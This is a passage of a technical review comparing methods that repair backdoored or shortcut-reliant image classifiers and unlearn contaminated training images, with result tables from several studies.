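Here z_j is the logit of class j. The penalty is zero once the logit of class c is at least m below the highest other logit. With m = 3, meeting this margin means class c has at most about 5% of the leading class's probability, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Training temporarily omits the ordinary loss on images of class c, and an additional term penalises images whose correct class is not clearly ahead.

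The penalty raises the amount a trigger must add to z_c to change the prediction, but doesn't require the network to unlearn the trigger. A trigger that adds 2 can't overcome a margin of 3, but one that adds 8 can. The size of the margin should therefore matter, and it did in an experiment on CIFAR-10. The researchers chose a low learning rate and used only 0.6% of the clean data so that ordinary fine-tuning would fail, and the attack still succeeded 93% of the time after such fine-tuning. With the penalty but without the additional term, margins of 1, 2, 5 and 10 reduced the success rate to 70%, 43%, 36% and 5%. Adding that term at a margin of 10 reduced it to 0.7%.

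In the second stage, the method compares the output weights of class c before and after the first stage. It finds the inputs to the output layer whose weights changed most, removes them, and fine-tunes the network to restore its accuracy on class c.

Prototype-guided repair, the method of Amula and colleagues, works on the representation instead of the logits. It averages the representations of clean images to obtain a prototype P for each class. The direction from class c to the target class t is

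V_c = P_t − P_c

A trigger has to move images of class c roughly along V_c, which the researchers confirmed by comparing V_c with the actual shift in poisoned networks. During fine-tuning, the method penalises the cosine between V_c and the gradient of the squared distance from the image's representation φ(x) to its class prototype P_c. With respect to the representation, this gradient points along φ(x) − P_c, so the penalty is large when an image lies on the side of its class that faces the target, and training pushes such images back.

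Trigger inversion can usually identify the target class. When it can't, a variant of the method treats each class as the target in turn. This variant also worked against an attack that made the model assign images from each class to a different class, reducing the attack's average success rate from 85% to 1%.

### Comparing the results

The table gives averages over the attacks in each study, before and then after the repair. It gives the amount of clean data as a share of the training set.

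| Repair | Study and test | Clean data | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Amula and colleagues, CIFAR-10, six attacks | About 5% | 93% → 65% | 92% → 93% |
| Distillation | Amula and colleagues, same test | About 5% | 93% → 34% | 92% → 89% |
| Prototype-guided repair | Amula and colleagues, same test | About 5% | 93% → 3% | 92% → 88% |
| Prototype-guided repair | Amula and colleagues, TinyImageNet, three attacks | About 5% | 96% → 18% | 57% → 44% |
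| Fine-pruning | Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, nine attacks | About 1% | 97% → 25% | 96% → 89% |
| Distillation | Yang and colleagues, same test | About 1% | 97% → 23% | 96% → 90% |
| Logit-margin repulsion | Yang and colleagues, same test | About 1% | 97% → 0.5% | 96% → 95% |
| Logit-margin repulsion | Yang and colleagues, ImageNet, seven attacks | About 1% | 94% → 0.7% | 82.5% → 82.3% |

Logit-margin repulsion has the best results, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images, while Amula and colleagues poisoned 1% for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, Amula and colleagues found that the older repairs did much worse than their inventors had reported at 10%. It would therefore be useful to test logit-margin repulsion at lower poisoning rates.

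The ImageNet test also probably used fewer than ImageNet's full 1,000 classes. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/1,200 and all the success rates are multiples of 1/1,100, which would fit 12 classes with 100 test images each. Finding one target class among 12 is easier than finding it among 1,000.

Amula and colleagues tested prototype-guided repair on triggers that more closely resemble accidental contaminants. They trained face classifiers in which sunglasses, a tattoo or a mask pushed the prediction towards one person. The repair reduced the triggers' success rate to 5% or less in all three cases, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it at 74% for sunglasses. However, in the sunglasses test, the repair also lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 72%.

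A developer who still has the poisoned training set can avoid these trade-offs. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, report near-complete removal with HARVEY, a method that filters the data and trains a new network instead of repairing the old one. HARVEY first trains a network to respond to the backdoor and little else, then rejects the training images that this network fits most easily. Across six attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the average attack success rate fell from almost 100% without a defence to 0.85%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.6%. HARVEY needs no images known to be clean, but it took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

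### Repairs in the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme added repair to its goals in 2022. Its tests included clean networks as well as poisoned ones, because a user who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor may apply the repair to a healthy one. The testers combined the reduction in attack success and the preservation of normal behaviour into a single score called fidelity. Reese and colleagues give these results for a round on image classifiers in June 2024:

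| Method | Remaining attack success | Clean accuracy, poisoned networks | Clean accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(Their text gives a fidelity of 0.94 for the last method.) Simple pruning harmed healthy networks more than poisoned ones. The other two methods leave the weights unchanged and add a second network, which compares the activations for each incoming image with those for 300 reference images, then rejects the image or changes its activations. Its developers trained this second network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned, and few users will have a comparable collection. The original network also keeps its backdoor, so anyone who runs it without the second network is unprotected.

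Some of the programme's other methods do change the weights. SEAM first trains the network on clean images with random labels, which makes it forget both its normal task and the backdoor. It then restores the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled images. In its developers' tests, SEAM outperformed earlier repairs. ETF-FT replaces the class vectors in the output layer with a fixed set in which every pair has the same cosine, −1/(K − 1) for K classes, and fine-tunes the other layers. Networks tend to approach this arrangement during long training, and the method's developers found that backdoors disturb it. However, Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that the backdoor is entirely gone.

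### Weakening one shortcut can strengthen another

Most studies of repair measure only the shortcut they set out to remove. Li and colleagues also measured other shortcuts, and found that many methods weakened one and strengthened another.

Their clearest evidence comes from UrbanCars, a dataset they built for this purpose. Each picture shows an urban or country car, with a background and a second object that each match the car's type in 95% of training images. For instance, a country car usually appears on a country road beside an animal such as a cow. The table shows how much accuracy changed from its level on data like the training set when one or both of these cues pointed to the wrong type. The balancing method leaves out training images until the chosen cue no longer predicts the car's type.

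| Training | Accuracy on data like the training set | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced for background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced for object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced for both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

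Balancing the backgrounds removed that shortcut but made the network rely about three times as much on the object. This fits the linear model described earlier, because once the background no longer helps, the network has more error left to correct using the object.

Part of the effect may come from the loss of training data. Only 5% of the images of each type have the unusual background, so balancing keeps about 10% of the training set. But a method that reweights the images instead of leaving some out also increased the effect of a misleading object, from 11 to 27 points. Balancing for both cues keeps only about 1% of the images, which probably explains the low accuracy in that row.

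The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. The next table shows the results of training only the output layer of a ResNet-50 on images changed in different ways. The texture column gives the change in accuracy on pictures with replaced textures, and the background column gives the change on pictures with backgrounds from other classes.

| Change to training images | ImageNet-W | Cartons with watermark | Texture | Background |
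|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Watermarks added | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Textures replaced | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Backgrounds changed | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| All three, with Last Layer Ensemble | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Replacing textures or changing backgrounds seems to have strengthened the watermark shortcut, since the gain on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points. But those six points are only three carton images, and overall accuracy on ImageNet-W hardly changed. The ImageNet figures show that a repair aimed at texture or background leaves the watermark shortcut in place, though they would not establish the Whac-A-Mole effect on their own.

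Li and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate output layer for each type of change to the images, plus one for unchanged images. All the output layers use the same representation. A small classifier estimates which type of change an incoming image resembles, and this estimate determines how much each output layer contributes to the answer. With separate layers, no single layer has to learn from changes that work against each other. For example, replacing textures can make a watermark stand out more.

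That additional classifier is essential on ImageNet. When the researchers averaged the output layers instead, the gain on cartons was 36 points rather than 10, and the loss on ImageNet-W was 17.8 points rather than 6.2. The complete method improved all the measures in both tables while reducing ordinary accuracy only slightly. However, the user has to know which shortcuts exist and be able to alter each one in the training images, so the method does not protect against a contaminant nobody has noticed.

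### Whether a repair lasts

A repaired network can still detect a trigger that it no longer uses to classify images. For example, retraining only the output layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged. If a feature in those layers still responds to the trigger and is almost constant on other images, a few contaminated images may be enough to restore the shortcut, as in the linear model.

In 2024, Min and colleagues reported experiments showing that repaired models can regain their backdoors after a little further training. A low attack success rate straight after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor has gone. A better test would be to train the repaired network a little further, as a later user might, and then measure the success rate again.

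Yang and colleagues added the pruning stage to their method partly to keep the effects of contamination from returning. The removed output weights stay fixed at zero during the fine-tuning that follows, so it can't restore those connections. A later user who trains all the weights would lose this protection.

A repaired model can relearn a shortcut particularly easily when the contamination was accidental, because no attacker has to supply the images. A developer might remove the watermark shortcut from an ImageNet network and later fine-tune the network on ImageNet again. The training set would still contain the watermarked images of cartons, and the network could relearn the shortcut from them.

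## Deleting the influence of contaminated images

A developer who finds contaminated images in the training set wants the network that training without them would have produced. Removing the images and retraining from scratch is the sure way to get it. Machine unlearning methods instead start from the contaminated network and try to reach the same result with a fraction of the computation.

### Training again from scratch

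Retraining works whatever the pattern looks like, because the new network is never trained on it, but it requires a second full training run. A developer can reduce this work by preparing for deletions in advance, for example by splitting the training set into 20 parts, training a separate network on each and combining their predictions by vote. Deleting three images then means retraining at most three networks, or 15% of the work. But if 500 contaminated images are scattered at random, practically every part contains some, so practically every network must be retrained. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that such schemes become much less efficient as the number of deletions grows.

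The retrained network is also the standard for judging methods that need less computation. The paired comparison described earlier, with a retrained network as the control, is a more useful test of these methods than checking whether the updated network still classifies the deleted images correctly. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) explain why accuracy on the deleted images is weak evidence of deletion. If deletion works, a network should misclassify images from a whole class that was deleted, but it should still classify most of a deleted random selection of clean images correctly. A network retrained without the watermarked cartons might well still classify them as cartons.

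### When some images are missed

Retraining removes a shortcut only if the developer has found nearly all the images that cause it. The linear model from the section on training shows why. In that model, a pattern's effect is r × q, where r is the error that other features leave on the marked images and q is the fraction of that error the pattern corrects. For the earlier example of three falsely labelled images among 60,000, the table gives the effect after retraining with some of the three still in the training set.

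| Marked images left | Effect, noise of 0.001 | Effect, noise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a distinctive pattern (the middle column), finding two of the three images achieves almost nothing.

Goel and colleagues found the same behaviour in real networks. They poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, by turning a few pixels in the bottom right corner white and changing the label to one fixed class. They then deleted between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, chosen at random, and retrained. Accuracy on test images with the trigger did not improve until they had deleted at least 80%. The trend was similar when they poisoned only 100 images, 0.2% of the set, which suggests that 20 or 30 missed images can keep a backdoor working.

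In the tests by Tran and colleagues, by contrast, retraining removed the backdoor even when their filter had missed some poisoned images. The filter looks for images with extreme representations, so it probably missed those in which the network responded least to the trigger. Goel and colleagues deleted poisoned images at random, which leaves behind some with a strong response to the trigger.

Deleting only some of the contaminated images can do more harm than deleting none. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds poisoned images to the training data along with others that cancel their effect. The attack takes effect only when the developer deletes the cancelling images at the attacker's request.

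### Continued training and gradient ascent

The simplest kind of unlearning continues the training on the remaining images. It resembles the fine-tuning described in the previous section, but with far more data, and it has the same weakness. In the linear model, the marked images and the noise together pull the pattern's weight b towards its final value, at a rate proportional to g·s² + v, where g is the contamination rate over the full set, s the size of the pattern and v the variance of the noise. After the deletion only the noise acts on b, which shrinks at a rate proportional to v. With plain gradient descent, forgetting is therefore slower than learning by a factor of

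(g·s² + v) / v = 1 / (1 − q)

For the distinctive pattern, with q = 0.98, that is a factor of about 50. If the pattern covers pixels that are black in every remaining image, v is zero and continued training never changes b.

Gradient ascent instead uses the deleted images, reversing the usual training step so that their loss rises. These images do activate the pattern's weight, b, so the steps can lower it. The steps are small at first, because the network fits the deleted images well and their gradients are small, but they grow as the loss rises. The method has no natural stopping point, and if it continues after b reaches zero, the pattern starts to push predictions away from the target class. The reversed steps also damage whatever else the network learned from those images, including the real features of the class if the labels were correct.

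### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the retrained weights in a single step. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, give the standard formula for deleting a set T of images:

θ_new = θ + H⁻¹ · Σ_{i in T} ∇L_i(θ)

Here θ is the trained weights and ∇L_i is the gradient of image i's loss. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss over the full training set. It measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step small in directions where the curvature is large.

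The formula calculates how the classifier would change if the weight given to the deleted images fell slightly, then extrapolates linearly to full removal. This can be accurate for one image among many. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) compared the estimates with retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits and found a close match.

For a rare, distinctive pattern the estimate can fail badly, and the linear model shows how. Take half the squared error as the loss. The curvature in the pattern's direction is then k·s² + n·v, with k marked images among n. Each marked image still has an error of r·(1 − q) after training, so the gradients of the deleted images add up to −k·s·r·(1 − q). The estimate is

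b_new = b − k·s·r·(1 − q) / (k·s² + n·v) = b − (1 − q)·b = q·b

The step leaves a fraction q of the pattern's weight in place, so it removes 2% of the weight when q is 0.98 and 67% when q is 0.33. It removes less the more thoroughly the network has learned the pattern. This is because the deleted images supply most of the loss's curvature in the pattern's direction, and the formula treats the loss as sharply curved there even though it will be nearly flat once those images are gone.

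A Newton step corrects this by using the curvature of the remaining images alone, n·v. The result is

b_new = b − k·s·r·(1 − q) / (n·v) = 0

which is exactly right if the noise on the few deleted images is ignored. It is exact because the squared error gives the linear model the same curvature everywhere. In a deep network the curvature changes as the weights move, so one step carries no such guarantee. The full Hessian of a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, would also have more than 100 trillion entries, which forces developers to approximate it. When v is tiny, the step divides one very small number by another, and small errors in either can ruin the answer.

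Rubinstein and Hopkins propose a compromise that divides each image's estimate by 1 − h, where h is that image's own share of the curvature. In the linear model, h is q/k. With a single marked image, h equals q and the correction is perfect, but with several it is imperfect, as the continuation of the earlier example shows.

| Method | Effect, noise of 0.001 | Effect, noise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
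| Before deletion | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Influence function | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Rescaled influence function | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Newton step, remaining data only | 0 | 0 |

The rescaled version adds up the effects of deleting each image separately. Deleting any one of the three has little effect while the other two remain, so the sum is far smaller than the effect of deleting all three. Rubinstein and Hopkins assume in their theorem that different images affect nearly perpendicular directions, and images that share a pattern violate this assumption. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) likewise criticises the standard method because adding separate effects cannot capture interactions among the deleted images.

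Where the assumption is reasonable, rescaling helps considerably. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained simple classifiers on fixed representations and deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. Their rescaled estimates stayed close to the results of retraining, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the change and became accurate only under strong regularisation. The same happens in the linear model, where the weight penalty used earlier lowers q from 0.98 to 0.05, so the ordinary estimate leaves only 5% of the pattern's weight.

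Influence estimates that are too small can still rank images correctly. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that the predicted effects of groups of training examples correlated well with the true effects even when the errors were large, though they showed that this correlation can fail. Influence functions may therefore be better at finding contaminated images than at deleting their effects. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to trace a misclassified test image back to the training images responsible, then retrains without those images.

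### Tests on neural networks

Yang and colleagues, who had shown that one to three marked images can leave a trace, also tried to delete that trace. They trained networks on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 with 3 to 100 images marked with their strongest random pattern, then gave two deletion methods the complete list of marked images. The first method continued training on the remaining images for 70 epochs (passes through the data). The second applied influence functions to the marked images as a group. The spurious score stayed about the same on all three datasets.

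The first result is more striking because the original training also lasted 70 epochs, so the developer would have used as much compute as a full retraining without removing the shortcut. The linear model predicts this for a pattern with a high q. It also predicts that influence functions fail, although approximation errors in a deep network could have caused this failure too.

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran a broader test of eight methods, in which each was given every poisoned image and could use up to 10% of the original training computation. One attack was designed to lower a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy on all images, and the table gives the network's test accuracy after deletion. Scrub moves the network's outputs on the deleted images away from its original outputs while keeping its outputs on other images similar.

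| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Continued training, all layers | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Scrub | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Continued training, last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Last layers trained from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Continued training recovered most of the loss. The paper describes Scrub as a complete failure against this attack, but its figures do not support that. Gradient ascent reduced the network's accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes.

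This attack is unusually easy to undo, however, because it causes errors on clean images, and training on those images corrects the weights. The other two attacks lack this property. One used faint changes to 750 correctly labelled images to make the network misclassify chosen test pictures. In the other, the researchers added random noise to 750 images, recorded the noise, and later checked whether the network's gradients on the original images still correlated with it. No method removed either effect completely, and continued training typically failed against both, even though accuracy on clean images stayed high. Most of the methods had appeared to work under a standard privacy test, which uses the loss to infer whether an image was in the training set.

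Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned images move the weights further than the same number of clean images do, so undoing the shift takes more steps. The shift is also nearly perpendicular to the gradients of clean images, so training on clean images hardly reverses it. The pattern's weight in the linear model behaves the same way. However, the image experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues did not include a backdoor with a visible trigger. The tests by Yang and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues are closer to that case.

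More recently, *MUBox* (2025) applied several deletion methods to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with up to 5,000 known poisoned images, and likewise found that their effectiveness varied considerably with the type of poisoning and the setting.

### Working from a few known images

When only some of the contaminated images are known, retraining without them leaves the rest in the training set, and a method that imitates retraining has the same problem. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that retraining is then no longer the gold standard. The better target is the network that would have resulted from training without any of the contaminated images, including those nobody has found.

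In tests by Goel and colleagues, selective synaptic dampening came closest to removing the influence of the poisoned images. For each weight, it measures how strongly the loss on the deleted images depends on that weight, and divides this by the same measure for the remaining images. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, it shrinks the weight. With only 50 of the 500 poisoned images known, the method restored correct answers on images with the trigger. A small sample is enough because the classifier uses the same few weights for all the poisoned images.

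The repair lowered clean accuracy by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. It failed completely when the contamination swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. The method evidently works only when the damage is concentrated in a few weights. In the backdoored networks, a few weights had ratios as high as 800, while the ratios stayed below 200 with swapped labels.

Both kinds of contamination in this study involved false labels, which affected the choice of settings for each method as well as the results. The researchers favored settings that changed the predicted class of the deleted images. This rule suits a horse labeled "dog", but a classifier should still recognize a watermarked carton as a carton after a successful deletion, so a developer would need a different rule for watermarked images.

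Another approach isolates the change that the backdoor made to the weights. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) does this by training the backdoored network further on images with the trigger. The method needs either a few images with the true trigger or, when the trigger is unknown, some clean images.

A developer can also use the contaminated network to find the remaining images and then retrain. HARVEY, the filtering method of Zhao and Wressnegger, reverses unlearning to obtain a network focused on the backdoor. It trains on suspicious images and applies gradient ascent to clean ones. To prevent the runaway growth described above, it applies the ascent for one epoch per round and only on images the network classifies correctly. The split between suspicious and clean images settles after about ten rounds. Some clean images have as low a loss as the poisoned ones, but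 losing a few clean images does far less harm than missing poisoned ones.

### Removing the images that matter most

The linear model suggests another way to cope with incomplete knowledge. The pattern's effect depends on r as well as q, so marked images that are hard for the network to classify by their content should matter most. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) tested this in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*. They measured how difficult each CIFAR-10 image was early in training, then drew a line through 100 images of one class, or 0.2% of the training set, and kept the true labels. After training with the 100 hardest images marked, the network assigned almost all test images of another class to the marked class when the line was added, compared with almost none when the 100 easiest were marked. With the easiest images, the network learned the line in the first epochs but later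 stopped relying on it.

The same asymmetry appeared in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In the version used for training, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses, so the network tended to classify women with glasses as men. Leaving out the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but leaving out up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, brought no improvement.

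Despite the warning about missed images, a developer who misses 90% of the contaminated images can still weaken the shortcut considerably if the 10% they find are the ones that contribute most to it.

The resulting method removes an equal share of the hardest images from every class and retrains the network, without needing to know which images carry the pattern. This worked on CelebA and on a set of 15 ImageNet classes with misleading backgrounds, where the network confused dog sleds with skis. But it works only if the pattern is too weak to change which images are hard. Most backdoor triggers are strong patterns, which make the images carrying them easy to fit. The hardest images are then mostly unmarked, and removing them strengthens the correlation.

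When the pattern is strong, Mulchandani and Kim need to know which images carry it, and they then remove the hardest of those images. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 74.8% to 90.9%, about the same as with the gradual training method described earlier, but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 92.5%.

Hard images can also be valuable, because they include unusual but genuine members of a class. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DRoP* that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers. But Fazla and Hashemi (2026) report in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that ordinary training on as little as 10% of the data, if well chosen, can outperform specialised methods for removing shortcuts.

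### A guarantee fixed before training

Differential privacy limits the influence of every image in advance, so that a few contaminated ones need no deletion. A training procedure has this property, with parameter ε, if adding or removing any one image changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε:

P(outcome with the image) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome without it)

Practical versions also allow a very small probability δ of exceeding the limit. The usual procedure caps the length of each image's gradient and adds random noise to the sum at every step, which hides the contribution of any single image. The gradient clipping that failed in the earlier tests does not add this noise.

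For k images the factor becomes e^(kε), so the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose clean training has a 0.1% chance of producing a network that responds to some trigger. With ε = 1, three poisoned images can raise this chance to at most about 2%, because e³ is about 20. With seven images the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. With ε = 0.1, the limit stays below 100% for up to 69 images, but a smaller ε requires more noise. The actual protection may be better, but the guarantee covers only a handful of images with stray marks, not an attack with hundreds of images.

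Accuracy is likely to drop most on rare classes and unusual examples because the noise, like strong weight decay, suppresses rare genuine features along with stray marks. Yang and colleagues also mention deletion methods that add noise after training to make the model statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one. This guarantee applies mostly to simpler models, and no efficient method yet provides it for neural networks.
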